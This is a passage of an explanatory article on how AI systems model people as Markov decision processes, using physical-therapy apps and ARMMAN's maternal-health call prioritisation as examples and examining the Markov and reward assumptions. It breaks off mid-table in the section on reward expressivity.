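# Modelling people as Markov decision processes: what AI systems assume about human behaviour

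## What it means to model a person as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. At each step, a decision-maker is in some situation, chooses an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new situation, where it chooses again. Mathematicians developed the theory in the 1950s. It is usually used to work out what a machine or an organisation should do, but researchers also use it to describe what people do.

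That second use matters for AI because a system that helps, predicts or steers a person needs some model of that person. For example, to be useful, a phone app for patients with an injured shoulder has to predict who will exercise tomorrow without a reminder, who will exercise only with one, and who will ignore it. An AI system's human model is whatever it uses to predict what a person will do and how that changes with what the AI does. A human MDP is a human model that treats the person as an agent choosing within an MDP of their own.

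### The parts

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, use the shoulder patient as their main example of a task that demands effort for a long time and pays back little at first. Each day she does her physical therapy or skips it. Her decision problem has five parts:

M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states. Each state summarises the features of the situation and the person that can affect the next step in the model. In the simplest version, the state is the shoulder's position on a recovery scale. The top of the scale is full recovery, and one extra state represents having quit the programme. Once the patient enters either of these two states, she stays there.

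The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a painful session last week makes the patient more likely to skip today, the state must include that session.

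A is the set of actions, here "do therapy" and "skip". T holds the transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another after a given action. A session may move the patient one place up the scale. Skipping may move them down or lead them to quit altogether.

R is the reward, a number that represents how much the person wants or dislikes each step. Therapy has a negative reward because it is a burden, and losing progress has one too. Recovery has a positive reward. Quitting also has a positive reward in this model, because someone who has quit no longer has to do the exercises.

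The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three days away counts for about 7.3 today. If γ is 0.1, it counts for 0.01.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. They note that for a person this includes the muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The reward is also part of the environment. The agent is therefore only the part of the patient that chooses actions. Her sore shoulder belongs to the environment, and so does her dislike of the exercises, because she cannot stop disliking them at will.

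### Policy, value and the Bellman equation

A policy, written π, is a rule giving the action, or the chance of each action, in every state. "Skip until the shoulder is halfway better, then do therapy every day" is a policy. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for someone who starts there and follows it:

V^π(s) = expected value of (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

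Adding this up over every possible future would be hopeless for all but the smallest problems. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gets round the difficulty by tying the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. In words: the value of being here is the reward from the best action now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the chances. In symbols:

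V(s) = max over a of Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and V is the value under the best available policy. The equation for any other policy has an average over the actions that policy takes in place of the maximum.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a therapy session costs the patient 1, moves her up one place half the time, and otherwise leaves her where she was. Recovery is worth 10. Skipping costs nothing and changes nothing. If γ is 0.9 and she is one place short of recovery, then keeping at it has a value V that satisfies

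V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

which comes to about 6.4. Skipping for ever is worth 0, so she does the therapy. For a patient two places short, the same calculation with 6.4 where the 10 was gives 3.4, and for one three places short it gives 1.0. At four places short a session comes out at about −0.6, and she skips. Her tastes and her patience are the same at every point on the scale, yet she would carry on from three places down and would never start from four.

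If γ is instead 0.1, a session is worth −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5 even when she is one place short of recovery, so she skips it. Skipping is the best policy for her MDP, but it never leads to the recovery she says she wants. Nofshin and colleagues call such an MDP "maladapted". Many other human models don't assume that people always take the best action. They use the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better actions are more probable but never certain.

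Unlike a record of past behaviour, a human MDP lets a designer predict how the patient would act in circumstances where nobody has yet observed the patient. To do this, the designer changes a number and solves the equation again.

### Where the person goes in the mathematics

An AI that acts on a person also makes a series of choices, so designers commonly model those choices as an MDP too. They then have to decide where in the AI's MDP to represent the person.

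Nofshin and colleagues model the patient as an agent whose MDP is nested inside the app's. The app observes her state and her previous action. It can do nothing, try to raise her discount factor for the day, or try to make the therapy less of a burden. The app's transition probabilities are the product of the probability that the shoulder responds a certain way to what the patient did and the probability that she chooses a certain action next, given what the app has just done. Because the app gets the probabilities of her choices by solving her MDP, it can predict what she would do if therapy were a little less unpleasant, and it can attribute her skipping to a specific cause.

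The model makes some strong assumptions about the patient. She knows the true chances that therapy will help, plans perfectly, and learns nothing along the way. The app's effect on her lasts one step, and then she returns to her old self. She never tires of the app's messages or thinks about what the app is doing. Nofshin and colleagues list most of these assumptions as simplifications and say that psychologists have not verified the model.

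An MDP can model a person without including what they want. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening, and its health workers have time to call only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that began choosing whom to call in April 2022 and went on to serve more than 350,000 mothers. Each mother is an MDP with two states. She is "engaging" in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The actions, though, are the health worker's: call or don't call. The model of each mother consists of four probabilities, which are her chances of engaging next week from each state, with and without a call.

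The model represents a mother as a process that moves between states as the AI acts. It assigns a reward of 1 for every week of engagement, but the reward is the programme's, not hers. Whether she finds the messages useful or dull, or already heard it all with her first child, can enter the model only through its effect on the four numbers.

That may be enough for ARMMAN's purpose. The system gives each mother a priority score, which is the smallest artificial bonus for *not* calling her that would make not calling as valuable as calling. A high score means a call is likely to do a lot of good, and the health workers ring the mothers with the highest scores. But the model cannot predict a mother's response to anything outside the two actions. If ARMMAN halved the length of its messages, for example, the four probabilities could not be used to predict the effect.

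The transition probabilities may also go out of date. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, point out that when an assistant treats its user as part of the environment, the user's policy becomes part of the assistant's transition probabilities. If users change how they respond, the probabilities the assistant is trying to learn change too. It also becomes hard to tell how much credit the assistant deserves, since its choices can look good only because the user has learned to anticipate the bad ones and work around them.

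A model can allow for that kind of behaviour by making the person a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. In a small example, the two make paperclips and staples. The human puts a weight of θ, a number between 0 and 1, on each paperclip and 1 − θ on each staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

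Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot with no other information about θ would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does best to make one of each, despite slightly preferring paperclips, because this teaches the robot about θ.

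No model that treats a person as acting alone would predict that. The therapy patient might similarly ignore two morning reminders so that the app switches to evenings. An app that models the patient as an ordinary MDP would probably infer that the patient dislikes therapy.

The second-player model assumes a lot about people. The human has to reason about how the robot learns, and the two could reach the best pair of policies only by coordinating perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to deal with coordination problems that this solution skips. Their game also keeps θ fixed throughout. They prove that the game reduces to a planning problem for one agent, which is far easier to solve than cooperative games of this type in general, but even the reduced problem can be very hard computationally.

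Gori and colleagues relate these choices by starting from a general game between user and assistant and asking whose policy the designer already knows. If the designer knows the assistant's policy, the game reduces to an MDP for the user, or a version of one in which the user sees only part of the state. If the designer knows the user's policy, it reduces to a similar problem for the assistant. If the designer knows neither, the whole game remains, and in general nobody can solve it in a reasonable time. Designers therefore simplify the problem by treating the person as a lone agent or as a process, partly because they have to.

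### Where the approach came from

Ordinary planning starts from a reward and works out behaviour. The human MDP grew out of two attempts to do the reverse. One came from computer science. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. One use they had in mind was finding out what reward a natural system is maximising. They also identified the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

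In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do something like this in their heads whenever they watch someone else. On their account an observer carries a rough MDP of the other person, with a goal, some obstacles and a cost for each move, and uses Bayes' rule to reason from the moves to the goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

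In the first of their three experiments, 16 participants watched dots, which the researchers introduced as aliens, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. They rated the goals as if the dots planned efficiently. If a dot went around the wall despite a gap that offered a short cut to one goal, participants rated that goal as less likely than when the wall was solid. The best-fitting version of the model allowed the dot to switch goals along the way.

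This experiment with animated dots is good evidence about how its participants interpret behaviour, and it suggests that people see others as roughly rational planners. It cannot settle whether people actually plan in a roughly rational way, because the participants only watched. Papers that cite this work to support modelling people as MDPs also need evidence about how people themselves plan.

### Why designers choose it

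The most practical reason to model a person as an MDP is that the planning methods already exist. Standard algorithms can solve the model to predict the person's behaviour, and an AI can use that prediction in its own planning.

Limited data is another reason to keep the model small. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, notes that learning algorithms in robotics may need thousands of interactions, while a health app gets tens to hundreds per person, and the patient may give up before the app has learned anything. A model with few parameters can be learned from less data. The chain model of effortful tasks, which includes the therapy patient as an example, has eleven parameters no matter how finely the scale of recovery is divided.

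The parameters also have psychological meanings. A low γ corresponds to impatience, which behavioural scientists call steep temporal discounting, and a large burden corresponds to finding the exercises unpleasant. These problems call for different remedies, perhaps guided practice in imagining the future for the first and a badge or cash reward for the second. An equally accurate black-box predictor would not help a physiotherapist choose between them.

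The last advantage is limited because different parameter values can produce the same behaviour. In the invented example above, a patient with a γ of 0.1 skips because a session is worth −0.5 to her. She would also skip with a γ of 0.9 if recovery were worth 1 to her instead of 10, because a session would then be worth −0.55. Nofshin reports this ambiguity as a general result for behaviour in a single environment, and suggests that observing people in several environments can reduce it. Gori and colleagues point out more broadly that for any behaviour, there is some reward function that makes it optimal, so calling a person a reward-maximiser rules nothing out. The predictions come from the limits a designer places on the reward and the other parts of the model. If those limits are wrong, a parameter with a readable name can still describe nothing in the patient.

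### The assumptions

Designers do not always state these limits. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) reviews 46 papers from major AI conferences and finds that most model what people know or want, while only a few model how people reason. Fixed assumptions often took the place of an explicit model. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes a person's own model of a task from the AI's estimate of that model. Every paper it surveys on AI systems that try to correct or inform a person's view of a task treats the two as the same.

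A process model such as SAHELI's makes fairly few assumptions. It assumes that its two states are enough to predict the next week and that the mothers will keep responding to calls as they did before. The standard human MDP needs all six assumptions below.

| Assumption | What it means for the therapy patient | A patient the model would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient state | Her recovery so far is all that matters for predicting tomorrow | She skips because a session hurt last week, though her shoulder is as strong as ever |
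| One numerical reward | Pain, boredom and recovery all trade off on a single scale | She will not miss her daughter's school play for any amount of recovery |
| Constant discounting | Every day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor | On Sunday she resolves to exercise on Monday, and on Monday she puts it off |
| Correct beliefs | She knows how likely a session is to help | She thinks the exercises are useless, and would do them if she knew better |
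| A fixed choice rule | She turns values into actions in the same way every day | She weighs things up when rested and falls back on habit when tired |
| Wants that the AI does not change | The app may prompt her, but what she cares about stays as it was | After a month of badges, she exercises for the badges |

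## The state: how much of a person's past the model keeps

The first of the six assumptions, a sufficient state, is the Markov property. In symbols, with s_t for the state at step t and a_t for the action, it is

P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, …, s_1, a_1) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The left side is the best prediction from the whole record, and the right side is the best from the present alone. The past may still affect the person, as long as s_t includes that effect.

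A weaker assumption lets the last few states matter. Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, define a Markov process of order h as one in which

P(x_t | x_{t−1}, …, x_1) = P(x_t | x_{t−1}, …, x_{t−h})

A process of order 1 has the ordinary Markov property. With weekly steps, the next state of a process of order 7 can depend on the last seven weeks but nothing earlier.

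In a human MDP, the Markov assumption covers the person's choices as well as the world around them. A model whose state contains only the therapy patient's shoulder can therefore predict the shoulder perfectly and still mispredict her choices.

### Two states for a mother

SAHELI, the system that picks which mothers ARMMAN's health workers should call, gives each mother only two states, engaging and not engaging. Here are some invented values for her four transition probabilities:

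| This week | Chance of engaging next week, no call | Chance of engaging next week, with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Not engaging | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Suppose Priya listened for ten weeks and missed this one, while Meena has missed the last ten. Both are now "not engaging". If they gave the same details when they registered, the model assigns each of them a 0.20 chance of coming back without a call and a 0.45 chance with one. They get the same priority score, although most people would guess that Priya is having a busy week and Meena has given up.

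A designer could use more of each woman's past by estimating the four probabilities separately from her own record, but one woman's record contains too little data. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) instead sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how they moved between the two states without calls. They then trained a classifier to assign each new woman to a cluster from her registration details, such as age, education, income and who owns the phone. With 40 clusters and two states, they had 80 possible priority scores with which to rank 7,668 women in the first field study. Verma and colleagues describe a later method in which a neural network predicts the four probabilities from the same kind of details. Under both methods, what a woman does after she enrols changes her state but not her probabilities.

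Mate and colleagues estimate that 48% of the women in the field study had less than a one-in-five chance of returning in a given week if no one called them. The model uses the same chance for a woman's first silent week as for her tenth.

The deployed system does keep some history of health workers' calls to each woman, but not of her listening. ARMMAN wanted to leave a minimum number of weeks between calls to the same woman, so the designers added "sleeping states" for women whom a health worker had just called.

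### Testing for memory

Danassis and colleagues checked the assumption against ARMMAN's records. They coded each week as engaging or not engaging. For every order h from 1 to 7, they counted how often each run of h weeks led to an engaging week, and turned the counts into transition probabilities. They then worked out how probable each woman's actual record was under those probabilities, took the negative logarithm, and averaged over the women. If l(h) is the result, a lower l(h) means a better fit, and the improvement over the ordinary Markov model is

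1 − l(h) / l(1)

It was about 10% at order 2 and reached 23% at order 7.

These are percentages of a logarithm, so a 23% improvement does not mean 23% more correct predictions. If the order-1 model typically gave a probability of 0.60 to what a woman did next, a 10% improvement would raise that probability to 0.63, and a 23% improvement to 0.67.

Some of the rise at high orders could also be an artefact. An order-h model has no full history for the first h weeks of a record, and the paper does not explain how those weeks were scored. If they were left out, the order-7 model had 24 weeks to predict in a 31-week record and the order-1 model had 30. That alone would lower l by 20%. At order 2 the same effect would be only about 3%, so the 10% there is firmer evidence.

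The result appeared again in Kilkari, a much larger Indian programme of the same kind, with over three million subscribers at a time. The government launched Kilkari, and ARMMAN runs it. Lalan, Verma and colleagues ran the same test on its records in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* and found an improvement of up to 15% at order 6.

### Forecasting without an MDP

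Instead of enlarging the state, Danassis and colleagues gave up the MDP. They trained a neural network to predict how much of next week's message a woman would hear, given her last eight weeks of listening and calls. To rank the women, they ran the network forward twice for each one, first assuming one call now and none later, then assuming no calls at all. Her score is

(weeks until she stops engaging, with a call) / (weeks until she stops engaging, without)

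A woman whom the network expects to last 12 weeks with a call and 4 without scores 3.

They compared the forecasting policy with the two-state policy by replaying the records of 2,252 women over 23 weeks, with about 45 calls a week. The forecasting policy prevented 90.8% more drops in engagement than the two-state policy. It also reached 71.6% of the women at high risk of dropping out, while the two-state policy reached 30.4%.

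The replay was a secondary analysis of old data, not a trial, and no health worker called anyone because of it. When the policy chose a woman whom ARMMAN had not called at that point, her record could not include her response to a call, so a second forecasting network predicted the rest. Danassis and colleagues point out that the policy calls only about 2% of women each week, so most records are replayed as they happened. But those women contribute the same outcome to both policies, so the whole difference between the policies comes from the women whose weeks the second network predicted.

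The forecasts were also rough. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 separates engaging from not engaging, the main network's predictions for the following week were off by 0.20 on average. In another version of the replay, the researchers removed each woman as soon as her record departed from what had happened, and the forecasting policy still did better. But the two policies differ in how finely they measure listening and how they rank women, as well as in how much history they use, so the replay cannot show how much of the gain came from history.

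Lalan and colleagues had a further reason to choose forecasting for Kilkari. The programme lacks the demographic details that SAHELI uses to predict a woman's four probabilities, so a system must rely almost entirely on her listening record. They tested their system on past data and in simulation before any deployment.

### What the extra history reveals

History can improve predictions even when the past has no effect on anyone, sometimes because of how the designer defined the states. *Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) borrows a maternal-health model with three states, in which a woman is "self-motivated" if she hears more than half of the week's content, "persuadable" if she hears between 5% and 50%, and a "lost cause" below that. *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2021) also starts from data with three states, but uses a coarser scheme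 that merges two of them into a single "bad" state.

Suppose that the three-state model is exactly right, with these invented chances for next week:

| This week | Self-motivated | Persuadable | Lost cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-motivated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Persuadable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lost cause | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the bottom two rows are merged, the model has to use one chance of recovery for every bad week, however long the bad spell has lasted. A woman in her first bad week must be persuadable, so her actual chance of recovering the next week is 0.40. That chance falls to 0.27 after two bad weeks in a row, 0.16 after three and 0.06 after ten. The length of the spell has no effect on her, and it helps to predict her recovery only because it is a clue to which of the two merged states she is in.

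Differences between people have the same effect. Imagine that half of the women who have just missed a week have a 0.8 chance of returning each week, and the other half have a 0.1 chance, whatever they did before. The average chance of returning is 0.45. After three more weeks, almost all the women still missing belong to the less responsive half, and their average chance of returning is 0.11. Danassis and colleagues appear to have pooled their counts over all the women, so their test would detect differences like these as well as real effects of the past.

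The difference matters to a health worker deciding when to call. If missing messages makes women lose interest, an early call can prevent further loss, but it has no such advantage if missed weeks only reveal who was never interested.

In Kilkari, some of the apparent memory may come from women's access to a phone. Many women share one with their family, and Kilkari still fails to reach about 23% of subscribers after nine call attempts a week. A two-state model would put a woman who hung up in the same state as a woman whose husband had the phone at work.

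Kilkari's rules depend on history too. The programme automatically removes anyone who hears less than a quarter of the message for six weeks in a row. No two-state model can represent this rule, because it would have to distinguish a woman who has had five such weeks in a row from a woman who has had only one.

### Adding history to the state

Any process of order h becomes an ordinary Markov process if each state is a run of h weeks. The designer can then keep all the usual planning methods, but the number of states grows exponentially. With two possibilities a week and h = 7, there are

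2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128

states. Each needs one probability with a call and one without, which makes 256 numbers in place of four. If earlier calls matter as well as earlier listening, the six previous decisions to call or not call multiply the states by 64. That makes 8,192 states and 16,384 probabilities. Measuring listening at nine levels instead of two, and leaving past calls out again, would give about 4.8 million states.

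There is far too little data for this. A woman the programme follows for 31 weeks provides at most 24 seven-week runs that have another week after them. She typically receives no more than one call in three months, so most possible runs will rarely or never appear with a call after them. Even with only four probabilities per cluster, Mate and colleagues had to fill in missing values for a few clusters.

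In a simulation by Danassis and colleagues, adding more history to the MDP's state made the MDP policy worse, probably because it spread the same data over many more states. With one week of history in the state, their forecasting policy kept 44% more of the simulated participants engaged than the MDP policy did. With two weeks its lead was 67%, and with five weeks it was 144%.

A designer who knows why the past matters can often summarise it with far fewer states than a full record would take. Kilkari's removal rule depends only on the number of consecutive weeks of low listening, so a model can represent it with seven states, including one for removal. A full record of six weeks takes 64.

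A crude state may also be worth keeping. SAHELI uses its model to choose whom to call, so a prediction error does no harm if the model still ranks the same women highest. Verma and colleagues kept the two states but fitted the probabilities to produce a better list of calls instead of the closest match to the data. This version did better in a trial, but its four probabilities are no longer estimates of how likely a woman is to listen, so a designer should be wary of using them for anything else.

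### Hidden states

A person's past often has lasting effects that nobody can observe directly, such as trust or mood. A hidden Markov model gives the person a state that follows the Markov property but that the AI can only infer from behaviour.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used one to model trust in an AI adviser. They recruited 245 people online to guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 20 guesses with an AI's advice, which was right 15 times, and learned after each guess whether it was correct. The model has one rule for how trust changes and another for whether the person takes the advice:

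P(z_t | z_{t−1}, x_t, e_{t−1}) and P(accept | z_t, x_t, e_{t−1})

Here z is the level of trust, x is the task and its stakes, and e records whether the previous advice was right and whether the person accepted it. The researchers tried two to six levels of trust and chose three using a criterion that penalises extra states.

The model predicted individual choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of following the advice. In the fitted model, people with high trust were about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that trust after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. Trust was also more stable when mistakes had worse consequences.

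Hidden states can carry a long memory with few parameters. Suppose an AI thinks a user is equally likely to have high or low trust, and that users accept advice 90% of the time with high trust and 40% with low trust. If this user rejects the advice, the probability of high trust falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The AI carries that number forward and updates it after the next choice, so every past choice can affect it. The drawback is that the user's state always remains uncertain, so the AI has to plan for all the possible states at once, which is much harder than planning in an ordinary MDP.

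It is also unclear whether the hidden state is trust. The researchers sorted the three states by how often people in each one accepted advice, then labelled them low, medium and high trust. Growing boredom over 20 similar tasks might have produced some of the same pattern. The model also relies on people finding out at once whether the advice was right, but someone who takes an AI's advice on a career or an investment may wait years.

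Sometimes the AI can ask the user about a state it cannot observe. Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy*, simulated users of a walking app who switch between being able and unable to walk. The part of the app that chooses messages cannot observe this state, but the user can write something like "I twisted my ankle", and a language model reads it and decides whether to hold back the next message. In their examples, the language model rightly held back a message from a user with a sore leg but wrongly sent one to a user with anxiety.

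### Habituation and recovery

People get used to reminders. A prompt that worked on Monday may do little by Friday, and a quiet week may restore some of its effect. A two-state model cannot represent this, and a full record of every message would be far too large. A single number that rises and falls can do it. In the simulator that Karine and Marlin use, the habituation level h changes as follows:

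- after a message, h rises by a fixed amount ε, up to a maximum of 1
- after a step with no message, h shrinks to (1 − δ)h

The extra walking that a message produces is proportional to 1 − h.

In an example with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a message would bring 1,000 extra steps from someone with no habituation. If h starts at 0, messages on three successive days bring 800, 600 and 400 extra steps. After a week of silence, h has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.29, and the next message brings about 510. The app needs to store only h to make these predictions, so the model satisfies the Markov property even though a message can affect the user for weeks. The simulator has a second number for the risk of quitting, which rises when a message does not fit the user's situation.

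People may tire of one kind of message and not another. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025), Li, Mintz and colleagues therefore give each type of message its own state, which changes each time the app sends or withholds it. They fitted such a model to data from a trial of workplace prompts to stand or walk, and used it to simulate office workers. In the simulation, a policy that tracked habituation did better than one that treated each message's effect as fixed. The test favoured this policy because the simulated workers followed the same kind of equations that it assumed.

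What the person does in response to a prompt may matter as well. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model a patient's capacity to engage with treatment, x, as

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·(prompted) + c·(followed the prompt) + noise

The higher x is, the more likely the patient is to follow the next prompt. The number a sets how much of today's capacity carries over, b is the effect of receiving a prompt, and c is the added effect of following it. If b is −0.4 and c is 0.6, a prompt that the patient follows raises her capacity by 0.2, and one that she ignores lowers it by 0.4. The same app would therefore raise or lower her capacity depending on whether it prompts her on good days or bad ones.

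To get realistic values, they fitted the model to a trial in which 16 people received prompts at work for up to four weeks. Receiving a prompt tended to lower capacity, more so for prompts to walk than for prompts to stand. Following a prompt tended to raise it. The estimates were quite uncertain, and the fit treated every day as a fresh start, so it could not detect fatigue that builds up over weeks.

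Among patients simulated from the fitted model, planning around capacity helped some a great deal. For others, up to about half under some conditions, simpler policies that didn't account for the future did well enough.

### When a richer state leaves nothing to test

Every process is Markov if the state is the person's whole history, because predicting from the state is then the same as predicting from the history. But such a model is useless, since no two people share a whole history and the model has no earlier cases to learn from.

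Hidden states can similarly make a model impossible to disprove. Suppose an app attributes every skipped session to a fall in the patient's hidden motivation, and its only evidence about her motivation is whether she skips. Without limits on how motivation can change, no pattern of skipping could count against the model. The model can fail if researchers limit the number of hidden states and test it on new people, as the trust study did.

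A habituation level is easier to test because it leaves out so much of the user's history. Suppose one user has just received three messages in three days, and another received dozens last month but none since. If both have h = 0.6, the model predicts that they will respond to the next message in the same way. A researcher can collect many such pairs and check whether the full record of messages improves the predictions, which would show that the state omits relevant information.

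ARMMAN's two-state model did badly in a test of this kind, even allowing for doubts about the size of the effect. The newer models have had less scrutiny. Li, Mintz and colleagues assume that the form of the habituation equations is known. Pulick and colleagues say they did not use their 16-person trial to compare their equation with alternatives, and they warn that planning with a poor model of the patient has its own drawbacks. The evidence that two states are too few is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular richer state.

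## The reward: treating what a person wants as a sum of numbers

The second of the six assumptions is that what a person wants can be represented by a single numerical reward at each step, added up over the steps. For the therapy patient, this means measuring a month of sore mornings, a working shoulder and a missed school play on the same scale.

Whether a sum of numbers can represent what a person wants depends on her preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use five axioms to describe which preferences a reward can represent. The person compares histories, which are sequences of things that happen to her and things she does. Since life is uncertain, she also compares lotteries over histories, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. A ≿ B means she likes A at least as much as B.

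### Four axioms for a single number

The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s.

Completeness means that for any options A and B, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them (A ≿ B or B ≿ A). Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. If he had thought them exactly equal, being able to contribute slightly more to the fight would have made him prefer joining. If he would still have had no preference, he did not think them equal, and completeness fails.

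Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A renter might ignore differences in rent of £50 or less and take the bigger flat, but take the cheaper flat when the difference is larger. If flat A has 60 square metres for £1,100, flat B has 55 for £1,050, and flat C has 50 for £1,000, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no three numbers can rank the flats as she does.

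Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into both sides of a comparison does not change it:

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C

Suppose a father has one football ticket and two children, Asha and Ben. He would be equally happy for either to go, but he would rather toss a coin than pick. The independence axiom implies that he should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ben the ticket. A defender of the axiom can answer that "Ben goes after a fair toss" and "Ben goes because Dad chose him" are different outcomes. The father's preference is then consistent with independence, because the outcomes he compares include how the ticket was allocated.

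Continuity means that if A ≿ B ≿ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose that in A the patient sees her daughter's play and has a therapy session, in B she sees the play without the session, and in C she misses the play. If she would not risk missing the play for any amount of therapy, every lottery with some chance of C is worse than B, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that preferences of this kind need a reward made of two numbers, where the second counts only if the first is tied. But few people have such strict preferences. The patient would probably book a session on the morning of the play, even though the bus home might break down and make her miss it.

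Someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility u for every history and ranks lotteries by expected utility. This utility is still one number for a whole history, with no reward for each step.

### From one number to a sum

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, links preferences across time. Let t be one step, and let t·A be that step followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

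u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse their order.

A promise can reverse a preference. Suppose a woman would rather spend Saturday at the beach, worth 3 to her, than help a friend move house, worth 1. If she promised on Friday to help, she would rather help. With t as the promise, A as helping and B as the beach, the right-hand side is −2γ(t), which is never positive. It would have to be positive to represent her preference for keeping her word.

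Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. Applying this repeatedly gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on, which is the sum a human MDP uses, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

They don't count well-known human biases as a refutation, because the axioms concern what people want, not how well they pursue it. This is a fair defence of using reward to state goals, but a weaker defence of a human MDP, which also uses the reward to predict what the person will do.

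Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula by comparing plans for the future instead of completed histories. Four of the seven axioms resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others are about planning:

- Dynamic consistency: a plan that is better before she acts is still better just afterwards. The patient who puts off the session she had planned strains this.
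- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: she is indifferent between plans that differ only in situations that will never arise. Some people, though, want to be the sort of person who would return a lost wallet, even if they never find one.
- Horizon continuity: following a plan for long enough and then abandoning it is almost as good as following it for ever. A farmer who cares only that the family never sells the land would disagree, since selling it after 500 years is as bad to her as selling it tomorrow.

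Even someone who satisfies all seven may not fit an ordinary MDP with one fixed discount factor. In Pitis's example, a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path for ever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis proves that there is always an MDP with a fixed discount factor that gets the best plan and its value right. But in the cliff example, that MDP ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one.

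Such a mistake could matter to a patient who will never manage daily sessions. Her app has to rank the easier routines by her preferences, and a reward that is correct about her ideal routine may rank them wrongly.

### Two states and a bedtime story

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who lists the acceptable policies and looks for a reward on states and actions that gives every policy on the list a higher value than any policy not on it. They prove that for some lists, no such reward exists.

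In a simple version of their main example, the world alternates between two states whatever the agent does. In each state the agent can do x or y. The designer wants it to do x in one state and y in the other, and does not mind which way round. Let the rewards for x and y be a and b in state 1, and c and d in state 2. Leaving out a factor that all four policies share, their values from state 1 are:

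| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | No | a + γc |
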